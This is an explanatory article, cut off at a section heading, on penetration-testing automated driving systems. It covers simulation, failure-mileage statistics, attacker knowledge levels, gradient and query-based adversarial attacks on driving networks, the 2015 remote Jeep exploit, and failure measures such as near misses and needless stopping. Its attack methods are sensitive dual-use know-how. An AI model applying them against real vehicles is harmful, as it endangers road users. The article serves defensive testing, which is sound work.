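# Penetration testing of automated driving systems: finding failures with limited knowledge and using them to harden the system

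## Automated driving systems and what it means to penetration-test them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Driverless taxis now use such systems in several American cities. A penetration test of an ADS is an authorised attempt to make it fail as an attacker could, so that its developers can fix the weakness first. Penetration testing comes from computer security, but an attacker does not have to break into a driverless car's computers to make it fail, because the car responds to whatever is in front of it.

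*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 0 to 2, the technology warns or assists a driver, who remains responsible for safety. A Level 3 system drives by itself but can ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system needs none under any conditions. Strictly, only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS), but researchers use the term loosely. The survey itself sometimes applies it to every level, so it helps to check whether the system that failed in an experiment was a robotaxi's software or a lane-keeping aid.

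### From sensor data to motion

In the modular design, which Tang and colleagues describe part by part, information passes along a chain of components. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of 3D points) record the street, while satellite positioning and motion sensors track the vehicle itself. *Perception* uses these recordings to locate the vehicle, often by matching lidar points against a detailed map, and to identify lanes, traffic lights and objects, mostly with neural networks. *Prediction* estimates where each moving object will go next, for example whether a cyclist will swing out around a parked van. *Planning* selects a route, then a manoeuvre such as slowing or changing lane, then an exact path and speed. *Control* converts that path into steering and braking commands and sends them to the car's electronic units over an internal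 network, the CAN bus. Researchers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle, and the part that chooses its path and speed the planner.

A mistake early in this chain may not change how the vehicle drives. In *SoK*, a review of 53 papers on attacks against driving AI and defences against them, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that a missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking. Object tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next, can also make up for a brief gap in detection. They simulated the most popular kind of attack, which targets the camera's recognition of stop signs, at 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the component often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. A tester who finds that the camera missed a sign has therefore found a possible failure, but still has to show that the car drove through the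 junction. More than 86% of the work they reviewed targeted perception and none targeted prediction or planning, though the count ends in 2021.

Some developers replace the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands, which is called an end-to-end design. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that such designs were used only for demonstrations. By August 2026, competitors of the robotaxi company Waymo were increasingly relying on them, according to Waymo vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai, who warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, because it would lose much of its head start if the end-to-end design worked.

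Waymo's design sits between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training), and training signals run through the whole model. But the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, helps interpret unusual scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane past it may be physically clear, but the model contributes a signal to turn around or take another route. Such models are too slow for real-time control, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so a faster path that combines the sensors does the moment-to-moment driving. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against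 physical limits and traffic law.

A tester can look for the cause of a failure in each explicit intermediate output, but a pure end-to-end network has few of these. The tester can examine the car's outward behaviour however many there are.

### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

The simplest simulation replays a recording. The other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the vehicle under test does, which produces false alarms. For example, if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind may hit the vehicle. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, so the car behind can brake too. An adversary (the person, program or learned agent that chooses conditions meant to make the system fail) needs closed-loop simulation because most interesting failures develop over several seconds of action and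 reaction.

Simulation is cheap, harmless and repeatable, and developers use it on a scale that no fleet could match. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles and has introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with generated images. It is less clear how far such simulations can be trusted. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the developer Waabi claims a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own method of comparing how its system drives in simulation and in reality. Other companies publish no similar measurement. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, argues that developers should have to prove their simulator's realism. That seems right, but a high average score would not show that a simulator is realistic enough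 for penetration testing, because an adversarial search ends up in unusual situations, where there may be little real driving to compare the simulation with.

A test track uses real sensors, tyres and brakes, and the tester can stage a hazard there without endangering the public. However, track tests allow few runs and simplify the surroundings. Public roads have real traffic, but nobody can responsibly stage a near-collision among people who have not agreed to it. Waymo maintains that driving without a human on board still reveals situations that simulation and supervised trials miss. A sensible approach is to search for failures in simulation, confirm selected ones on a track, and use road data to learn what traffic is really like. Shen and colleagues made a similar compromise in their test platform, which centres on simulation but also uses real vehicles.

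### Penetration testing, in computers and on the road

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions in its glossary entry *penetration testing*. In one, evaluators mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. In another, assessors work under specific constraints, and a third adds that they use all available documentation, including source code. The term therefore does not specify how much testers know about the inside of the system. They know everything in a white-box test, some things in a grey-box test and nothing in a black-box test. Authorisation and reporting distinguish a test from a crime. In IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, testers first agree the scope and obtain permission, then map the points of attack, exploit the weaknesses, document what an attacker could have done next, and deliver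 their findings with recommended repairs.

A network attacker needs an open port or a stolen password, but an attacker targeting driving behaviour can use the ADS's sensors, which take input from anyone within range. The attacker can act entirely through other vehicles, roadside objects or the appearance of a sign, without touching any software. But many laboratory attacks on image recognition alter individual pixels, which an attacker at the roadside cannot do, and Shen and colleagues treat turning a pixel change into a sticker or an object as a separate research problem.

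The second is what counts as success. Testers judge it by what the vehicle does, since there may be no security feature to defeat and every line of code may run as its programmers intended. Shen and colleagues group the attackers' goals into safety hazards such as a collision, violations of traffic rules such as running a stop sign, and loss of mobility, as when a car waits indefinitely for an obstacle that does not exist. Only safety hazards can injure somebody directly, but a robotaxi stuck in a junction blocks everyone behind it. Sufficiently hostile traffic can make any driver crash, so a collision alone does not prove a weakness in the system. This complication is rare in computer security.

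In regression testing, developers rerun a fixed set of scenarios after each software change to check that nothing has broken. A scenario consists of a road layout, the starting state of all traffic and the way the other road users then behave. Regression testing guards against known problems, whereas a penetration tester looks for scenarios that are not yet in the set. Developers can then add these scenarios to it.

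Hacking the vehicle's network is different again, and the standard example dates from 2015. Researchers had shown since 2010 that forged messages on the CAN bus could affect a car physically, but critics replied that the attacker would need to be close to the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) then described a remote attack on an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee. In the public demonstration, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Valasek and Miller entered through the touch-screen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The Jeep had no ADS, but even one with flawless perception and planning would not have helped, because the forged commands entered the system below those layers. Conversely, a firewall would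 not catch a driver who provokes a robotaxi into a bad swerve, so a manufacturer needs both kinds of test.

### Why ordinary driving does not find rare failures

It may seem simpler to let the cars drive until the failures turn up. The arithmetic is discouraging. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and assume that *p* stays constant and that miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a developer needs so many clean miles that a car with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of managing them:

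(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the think tank RAND, gives the same figure and adds that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which lowers *n* only slightly, to 272 million miles.

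That is the best case, in which nothing goes wrong. Measuring a rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, takes far longer, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
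| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure of 275 million, but this does not complete the proof. The company's own analysis gives 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, about three in all, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That record is impressive and provides real evidence about injuries, but it is not failure-free. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a single fatal crash among the three would raise the required mileage to about 435 million. The evidence also arrived after the cars were in service, while the RAND argument concerned proof before release.

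The assumption of a constant *p* is weak too. Developers change the software and enter new cities, so the early miles were driven by a different system from the current one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for system-safety researchers, one contributor cites Phil Koopman's point that such assumptions of invariance are normally wrong. The contributor still finds the calculation useful because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions. He also objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence a developer already had.

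The position is worse for somebody trying to *find* a failure. If a combination of circumstances that defeats the system arises once in a billion miles, a fleet that covers 200 million miles has about an 18% chance of meeting it even once. An adversary who can construct that combination in a simulator needs only one run to produce the failure, although finding the combination may take many. An attacker on the road can also arrange the conditions deliberately, and the probability *p*, which is an average over ordinary traffic, does not limit how often the car fails when that happens. Adversarial testing shows that a failure can happen, but the tester has to work out separately how likely it is.

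### Test, diagnosis, repair and retest

Finding a failure is the first step of a cycle. Suppose the ego vehicle hits a cyclist coming round a parked van. Engineers diagnose whether perception missed her, prediction wrongly expected her to stop, or the planner braked too late, since each fault needs a different repair. After the repair, they rerun the original scenario and then vary it, for example with another speed or a wider van, because a repair that works only in the exact original case fixes very little. They then run a regression set to check that the car has not started braking unnecessarily for parked vans.

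Waymo describes a loop of this kind. An automated evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company generates better alternatives for those events as training data, then tests the improved system in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo deploys the system only after a separate safety review. This loop starts from events the fleet encountered, whereas a penetration test uses events that somebody designed. An outside tester would also be useful because the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model and could in principle share its blind spots.

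The Jeep case shows how much can go wrong after a penetration test finds a vulnerability. According to the manufacturer's chronology (FCA US, 2015), a third party's test found the vulnerability in January 2014, a year and a half before the public demonstration. The supplier began work at once, and new cars had the main improvements from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models did not get theirs until July 2015. FCA US maintained that the vulnerability was not a legal defect and said it knew of no attack outside research. It still recalled the vehicles at the regulator's request, about 1.4 million by the estimate in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015). The day after the company filed its recall report, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and whether the same cars had other vulnerabilities.

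## White-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge of the system

Suppose a planner merges into any gap longer than 18 metres. A tester with the source code can read that number and stage a gap of 19 metres with a fast car behind it. A tester without the code has to try one gap after another and watch what the vehicle does. Both may find the same failure, but the second will probably need many more runs.

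Shen and colleagues count the sensor parameters and the design and implementation of the AI components under attack as white-box knowledge of a driving system. They call an attack black-box only if the attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle.

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) divides the tester's knowledge more finely, in a survey of attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A tester may know such a policy's specification (what it observes, which algorithm trained it and what earned a reward), its training data, or internal values such as the weights of its neural network. The survey's black-box tester can monitor the system's inputs and outputs. On a car, even this requires considerable access, because a person on the pavement can see the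 car brake but not the camera image or object list that the planner received. An attack described as black-box in one paper may therefore count as grey-box in another.

### What "grey-box" can mean

The term covers at least four different positions:

| What the tester has | What stays hidden | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of the vehicle's motion | The controller that chooses steering and speed | The tester can calculate where any decision might go wrong, and query the controller only there |
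| The architecture of a neural network | Its trained weights | The tester can train a similar network and look for failures in that |
| The outputs of individual modules, such as detected objects with confidence scores | The code and weights | The tester can see how close a module came to an error, which some fuzzing tools use to guide their search |
| Recordings of what the system observed and did | Everything else | The tester can model its usual behaviour and look for moments that do not fit |

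A supplier's engineer might know the architecture but have no recordings, while an insurer might have only recordings. None of the grey-box attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed required the model's weights, but eight required its confidence scores and three required detailed sensor parameters.

Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, use "gray-box" for a system with known vehicle dynamics and an unknown controller. They note that other researchers use it for a system whose dynamics are also unknown, which the tester approximates with a simple linear model during the search. A test report that lists what the tester knew about the system is therefore safer than one that relies on the label.

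### Queries and control

Besides knowledge of the system, the tester's resources include a query budget, the number of queries the tester can make. A query is one run of the system under test whose outcome the tester can observe, and the time it takes varies widely. Yang and Ozay ran S-TaLiRo, a black-box search tool, on several simulated controllers. For a simple rule-based controller, 10,000 runs took about 70 minutes. For a pair of cars that each solve an optimisation problem at every step, 50 runs took almost 13 hours. At that speed, 10,000 runs would take more than three months. Queries to a real car take even more effort, because somebody has to stage each encounter.

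The tester's control over the system also matters. Demontis and colleagues distinguish an attacker who monitors a quantity from one who changes it, and list what an attacker might change: the surroundings, the observations that reach the policy, the commands that reach the steering and brakes, or the rewards during training. An attacker who can rewrite the camera image may do more damage with no knowledge of the system than one who knows every weight but can only drive another car alongside.

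The car industry has a standard that keeps these things apart. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes an example method for rating how feasible an attack is. One factor is the attacker's knowledge of the "item", the standard's word for the system under assessment. The assessor asks how secret the information is that the attack requires:

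| Information required | Who has it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and partners under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Confidential | Particular teams inside the developer | 7 |
| Strictly confidential | A few individuals | 11 |

The assessor then adds points for the time the attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, and how narrow the window of opportunity is. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The number of queries is not a separate factor, but an attack that needs many of them would score higher for time and probably for opportunity.

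### Gradients and surrogate models

A tester with white-box access to a neural network can compute its gradient. Let *x* be the network's input and *J*(*x*) a score that falls as the output approaches what the tester wants, for example the difference between the current steering command and a hard right turn. The gradient ∇*J*(*x*) contains one number for each input value, the rate at which *J* changes when that value increases slightly. Standard training software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. The tester changes each input value slightly in the direction that lowers *J*, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the output has changed enough or the disturbance has reached its permitted size.

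The tester can compute gradients only for the parts of the system that they can differentiate. Many simulators provide no gradients for the physics or the other traffic, so the tester may have a gradient for the steering command but none for the collision. Like a missed detection, a changed steering command can be harmless. Yang and Ozay note that a car can sometimes avoid an obstacle equally well by turning left or right.

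A tester without the weights can use a surrogate model, a model they can inspect or run with few resources in place of the real system. They collect examples of the real system's behaviour, train the surrogate to reproduce them, and use its gradients to search for failures. They then try the most promising results on the real system. This works to the extent that failures transfer, meaning that a failure found on one system also occurs on another. The search requires no queries to the real system, although collecting the examples may. Every failure found on the surrogate remains a candidate until the real system reproduces it.

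Demontis and colleagues describe an attack that copies a reinforcement-learning agent by watching its actions. The attacker first identifies the family of algorithm that trained the agent, then trains a copy to choose the same actions in the same situations. The attacker can aim for accuracy, which means the copy performs at least as well as the original, or for fidelity, which means it behaves like the original, including its errors. A penetration tester needs fidelity, because a copy that brakes correctly where the real car does not would fail to reveal that fault.

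### Working backwards from the vehicle's dynamics

The motion of a car is much easier to model than the software that drives it. Yang and Ozay take advantage of this by starting from the failure and working backwards. They assume that the tester knows the equations of motion, the largest possible disturbances and the largest possible sensor errors. The controller is hidden, but the tester can give it any observation and see which action it chooses. The search proceeds as follows:

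1. Take the set of states from which disturbances can force a failure whatever the controller does. Call this the target set, *T*.
2. Find an observation *y* at which every action could go wrong. For each action *u* there must be some true state *s* that a sensor error could make look like *y*, and some disturbance *w*, that together lead into *T*.
3. Query the controller once, at *y*, to learn which action it really chooses.
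4. Calculate all the states that could look like *y* and from which this action, with some disturbance, leads into *T*. These become the new *T*.
5. Repeat until *T* contains a permitted starting state. Then run the scenario forwards, choosing the sensor error and disturbance at each step so that the vehicle stays on the path to failure.

With *f*(*s*, *u*, *w*) for the next state, and *s* ~ *y* for "*s* could look like *y*", the second step looks for an observation in the set

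{ *y* : for every *u* there are *s* ~ *y* and *w* such that *f*(*s*, *u*, *w*) is in *T* }

The controller does not appear in this formula, so a more complicated controller does not make the calculation harder. If no observation satisfies the condition for every action, the algorithm divides the actions into smaller groups and tries each group. The permitted starting states exclude those from which disturbances alone could force a failure, so a failure also depends on the sensor errors and the controller's response to them.

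In one example, two identical self-driving cars approach a junction with no traffic lights or signs. Their planner gives priority to whichever car can cross sooner. Each car measures its own position to within 0.25 metres and the other's to within 1 metre. Dozens of simulations with random errors produced no collision, but the search found one in about 29 minutes. The two cars had the same position and speed, but the measurement errors led each planner to calculate that its own car had priority, so both accelerated.

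Another example is a neural network that uses camera images, each containing 3,072 numbers, to steer past a stationary truck. Yang and Ozay searched over small errors in the car's position instead of over the pixels, and gave the network the image a camera would have recorded from the wrong position. This reduced the problem to two dimensions, and the search took 41 seconds. The failure was in the middle of the road, where the network's output switches sharply between passing the truck on the left and on the right.

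Yang and Ozay compared the two methods on eight controllers, and S-TaLiRo found a failure in only one of them, even after hours of running. They call the comparison unfair because S-TaLiRo is not given the equations of motion. It is unfair as a ranking of search algorithms, but it also gives some idea of how much knowing those equations helps a tester.

The method applies only to controllers without memory, which act only on the latest observation, whereas a production system tracks objects over time. It can also miss failures that exist. It worked back to a permitted starting state in 11 of 18 randomly generated problems with simplified motion. The failures it constructed were hard to find by chance, since ten random simulations from each starting point, 180 in all, produced only six violations. The largest problem had ten state variables. A junction with several cars, cyclists and pedestrians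 has many more, so the method looks better suited to examining one encounter in detail than to testing a complete robotaxi.

### Modelling recorded behaviour

A tester may have only logs of ordinary driving, without access to the system's equations or neural network. The three-stage method in *ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) uses such logs to decide when to disturb the vehicle. Sharif and Marijan tested a driving policy that steers, accelerates and brakes from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

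They first recorded 50 ordinary drives in each of three scenarios: a straight road, a pedestrian crossing and a three-way junction. Each record pairs an image with the policy's action.

The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what reward a driver appears to pursue. One network imitates the policy, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded pairs from imitated ones. For an image *s* and an action *a*, the discriminator's output *D*(*s*, *a*) lies between 0 and 1, and the inferred reward is

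*R*(*s*, *a*) = log *D*(*s*, *a*) − log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))

The reward is high when the pair resembles the recorded driving and low otherwise. Sharif and Marijan computed *R* over additional ordinary drives and set each scenario's threshold two standard deviations below the mean.

In the third stage, they reran the simulation. Whenever *R* fell below the threshold, they added a very small amount of random noise to the camera image or to the movement of the other road users.

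On average, this disturbed 9.8% of the states and produced a failure rate of 34.3%. Adding the noise at random moments disturbed 49.8% of the states and produced a failure rate of 11%, while adding it all the time produced a rate of 11.2%. The benefit depended on the scenario. On the straight road, the policy never hit anything and only occasionally left its lane. At the pedestrian crossing, collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.8% in ordinary driving to 48.8% when the noise affected the pedestrians' movement.

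Continuous noise disturbs every state, including those the selective method would have chosen, yet it produced a third as many failures as that method. Perhaps constant noise changes the route so that the vehicle never reaches the situations it handles worst. Part of the difference may also come from the particular policy or from chance, and a repetition with several separately trained policies would be needed to find out. Sharif and Marijan interpret a low *R* as uncertainty, but the discriminator measures only how typical an action is, so an unusual decision would score low even if the network strongly favoured it.

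Sharif and Marijan also report a first pedestrian collision after 925 simulation steps, compared with 4,060 for an earlier method that trains an adversary. The earlier figure comes from a different simulator and driving system, and they accept that the methods cannot be compared on equal terms.

Although the approach is described as black-box, it requires the exact images the policy received and the action it took each time. During the test it also requires live access to the images and actions, and to the camera feed if the noise is added there. A developer would have all of this, unlike someone filming a robotaxi from the pavement.

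### Estimating gradients from queries

A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still estimate a gradient. For input number *i*, they raise it by a small amount *h*, lower it by the same amount, and compare the scores:

∂*J*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*J*(*x* + *h* **e**ᵢ) − *J*(*x* − *h* **e**ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here **e**ᵢ stands for a change in input *i* alone. The method needs two queries per input. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 inputs, so one gradient takes 393,216 queries. At a hundredth of a second per query, one gradient would take 66 minutes, and an attack with 100 steps would take four and a half days. A white-box tester gets the same gradient from a single backward pass.

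Changing all the inputs at once, in a random direction, avoids this cost. If **u**₁ to **u**_q are random directions of length 1 and *d* is the number of inputs, then

**ĝ** = (*d* / *q*) Σ [*J*(*x* + *h* **u**ₖ) − *J*(*x*)] / *h* · **u**ₖ

is an estimate of the gradient that needs *q* + 1 queries. With 50 directions, the cost falls from 393,216 queries to 51. The estimate is rough, because 50 directions cover very little of a space with 196,608 dimensions, and an individual step may be a poor one. The search can still make progress if its steps lower the score on average. Methods of this kind are called zeroth-order because they use values of *J* and no derivatives.

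Both formulas need a score that changes gradually. If the tester learns only whether the car crashed, almost every small change gives the same result, so the estimated gradient is zero.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) applied the random-direction method to two policies on a simulated highway. A deep Q-network (DQN) chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or accelerating, while a policy trained with the DDPG algorithm sets the steering and acceleration directly. Both receive the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles. The attack altered these values at every step, aiming to make the DQN accelerate constantly and the DDPG policy turn right at full throttle. It used only the sign of each estimated gradient component, so every input moved by the same amount in each of up to 100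 iterations. The researchers tuned the attack to keep the changes within about 10%.

The mean reward over 100 episodes fell by 65% for the DQN policy (from 310.58 to 108.22) and by 80% for the DDPG policy (from 232.78 to 45.44). The reward combines speed, lane position and collisions, so these figures are not crash rates. Zhang and colleagues give no results for random errors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the optimisation.

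The experiment also makes the generous assumption that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle and can continuously alter every sensor value. For the DQN, the attacker also reads the value that the network assigns to each action, not just the action it chooses, which Shen and colleagues would class as grey-box. The experiment didn't really need random directions either, because even 30 vehicles with four numbers each make only 120 inputs, for which the two-sided method would take 240 queries.

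The attack is also harder to carry out on the road than in a simulator. With ten random directions, 100 iterations need 1,100 queries for a single driving decision. A simulator can pause during these queries, but a moving car cannot, and its policy would act on each trial input. The attacker would therefore need a separate copy of the policy to query. Demontis and colleagues describe one alternative, a universal disturbance that the attacker computes beforehand and that works in many states.

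### Should a tester imitate an outsider?

Most early research gave the attacker full knowledge. The review by Shen and colleagues, which covers papers from 2017 to 2021, includes 36 white-box attacks (66.7%), 13 grey-box attacks (24.1%) and 5 black-box attacks (9.3%). All but one of the grey-box and black-box attacks came from the last two years of that period, so research was already shifting towards attackers with less knowledge. The more recent survey by Demontis and colleagues lists 50 attacks across all three levels, but it includes games and robots as well as cars, so its proportions are not directly comparable.

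Shen and colleagues welcomed the change because they consider limited knowledge more practical. A black-box tester works without the model's weights, as a stranger at the roadside would, so a stranger could also find the failures the tester finds. A white-box tester may spend weeks on a weakness that nobody outside the company could exploit. Black-box tests also let a regulator or insurer examine a car without the manufacturer's cooperation.

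An attacker who lacks inside knowledge today may gain it later. Engineers change employers, suppliers hold parts of the design, and anyone can buy a car with a driver-assistance system and take it apart. The attacker may also be able to train a surrogate model. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works, so they rely on the secrecy of a key, which is easy to replace. A driving policy has no such key, so if its weaknesses leak, the developer has to retrain or redesign it. The scoring in ISO/SAE 21434 also gives secrecy limited weight. An attack that requires strictly confidential information scores 11 points for knowledge, but its feasibility is still rated high if it is easy in every other respect.

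Limited time is another reason for developers to use their knowledge of the system. A test may last a few weeks, while attackers as a group can keep trying for as long as the car stays in service. With source code and gradients, the tester can find in those weeks some of the failures that outsiders would eventually find by trial and error. A black-box test may find nothing only because the query budget ran out.

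Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful for evaluating the worst case, and they write that it provides an upper bound on the loss of performance. That is true if the search is perfect, but a real white-box attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a better search might find a larger one. Gradients can also mislead the search, since a network's output may barely change around one input while the network fails badly a little further away, where a search with larger random changes would find the failure.

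Developers should therefore use everything they know about the system when testing, but also include some black-box searches. When they find a failure, they can try to reproduce it with only the knowledge, queries and control that a plausible attacker would have. If they succeed, the repair is urgent. Otherwise it can wait longer, but the weakness should stay on the repair list because ordinary traffic might produce the same conditions without an attacker.

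## What counts as a failure, and which failures are fair

Before the search begins, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, usually by writing down a safety property. This is a statement that is either true or false of a whole run, such as "the ego vehicle never touches another road user" or "the ego vehicle stops at every stop sign". A run is a failure if the statement is false. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*. Let *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) be the true states of the traffic over time, and ψ a property of such sequences. The adversary looks for a disturbance *x*, a change to the traffic, the surroundings or the sensor readings, that turns *s* into a sequence *s*′ that violates ψ. Such an *x* is a counterexample to the claim that the system satisfies ψ.

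The property has to refer to the true states because a car that never detected a cyclist has no record of hitting one. One run may also not be enough to show that *x* causes a failure. Molina-Markham and colleagues point out that a failure can have some cause other than *x*, and that *x* may not produce a failure every time. They therefore estimate the probability that *x* leads to a violation, and accept *x* as a counterexample only if that probability is above a chosen level. A tester whose simulator takes little compute can get a similar estimate by running the scenario many times with the disturbance and many times without it.

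### Collisions, broken rules and near misses

Collisions are the most serious failures and the easiest for a simulator to detect. But a good system rarely collides, and recording only whether a collision occurred does not distinguish a run with a wide safety margin from a near miss.

Traffic law provides more properties to test. A tester can check compliance with a speed limit or a stop line by measurement, but other rules are harder to test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, observe that traffic laws are well defined until one reaches the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Even a precise rule may need exceptions, since a driver sometimes has to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. A violation can matter even when it hurts nobody, because a car that runs a stop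 sign at an empty junction might also run one in front of a bus.

A near miss is a run without a collision in which some measure of danger crossed a threshold. The most widely used measure is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until two road users would touch if both continued as predicted, usually at their present speeds. For one vehicle behind another in the same lane,

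TTC = *d* / Δ*v*

where *d* is the gap and Δ*v* is the closing speed, the rear vehicle's speed minus the front vehicle's. If the rear vehicle is no faster, the TTC is infinite. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts it as a drawback that somebody has to choose a threshold. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, chose 1.5 seconds when they tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In 300 simulated cut-ins with errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, they counted nine collisions and ten near misses.

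TTC works well for one car following another but poorly at junctions, as Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of such measures. Two cars on crossing paths have a finite TTC only if they are predicted to be in the same place at the same moment. If they are predicted to miss each other by half a second, the TTC is infinite, although most passengers would call that a near miss. For crossings, a tester can instead use the post-encroachment time, the time between the first car leaving the shared area and the second entering it. Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures.

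Near misses are useful because they are more frequent than collisions and show a tester where to look. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first searched for conflicts, which are hazardous situations that need not end in a crash, and then altered them to produce collisions. A single run of their method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, found up to 12 distinct types of collision, twice as many as the best earlier methods. Near misses are less reliable as a substitute for collisions when measuring safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that "almost an accident" has a steady relation to "an accident" in the difficult, rare cases that a penetration tester looks for.

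### Needless stopping

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every property so far. The tester therefore also needs a property that such a car violates. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, studied planners that stop, or abandon a necessary turn or lane change, without good reason. They call this a semantic denial of service, after the attacks that make a website unavailable. The property looks simple:

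*safe to drive* → *do not stop*

The difficulty is deciding when it is safe to drive. Wan and colleagues do this with rules they call planning invariants. Each rule specifies what the planner should do in a given driving situation as long as the surrounding objects meet certain conditions. When the car is following a lane, for example, the planner should keep driving if all stationary objects are outside the lane, pedestrians are off the road and show no sign of entering it, and other vehicles are behind the car or irrelevant to its path. Cases with an object in the lane are excluded because stopping for it is correct. The researchers derived the conditions from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

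They found one of the faults in Apollo 5.0, whose planner added a fixed margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary object, even one outside the lane. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, objects just beyond both edges could reduce the calculated space to 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car was 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treated an empty lane as impassable and stopped the car permanently. The researchers confirmed the fault in version 6.0 and found a similar one in Autoware, another open-source system, which used even larger margins.

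Altogether they tested three planners in eight kinds of driving situation and found nine such vulnerabilities. They had access to the source code. Seven of the vulnerabilities could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. They checked the results by hand and found no false alarms.

Needless stops can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. An emergency stop on a motorway exit, for example, can cause a crash behind the car. Wan and colleagues also describe a video of a Waymo car that was held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to pass it. They suspect the planner, because the in-car display showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo had not published a cause. A tester should check for collisions and needless stops together,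 because otherwise a developer could eliminate one kind of failure by causing more of the other.

### How hard the ego vehicle would have to brake

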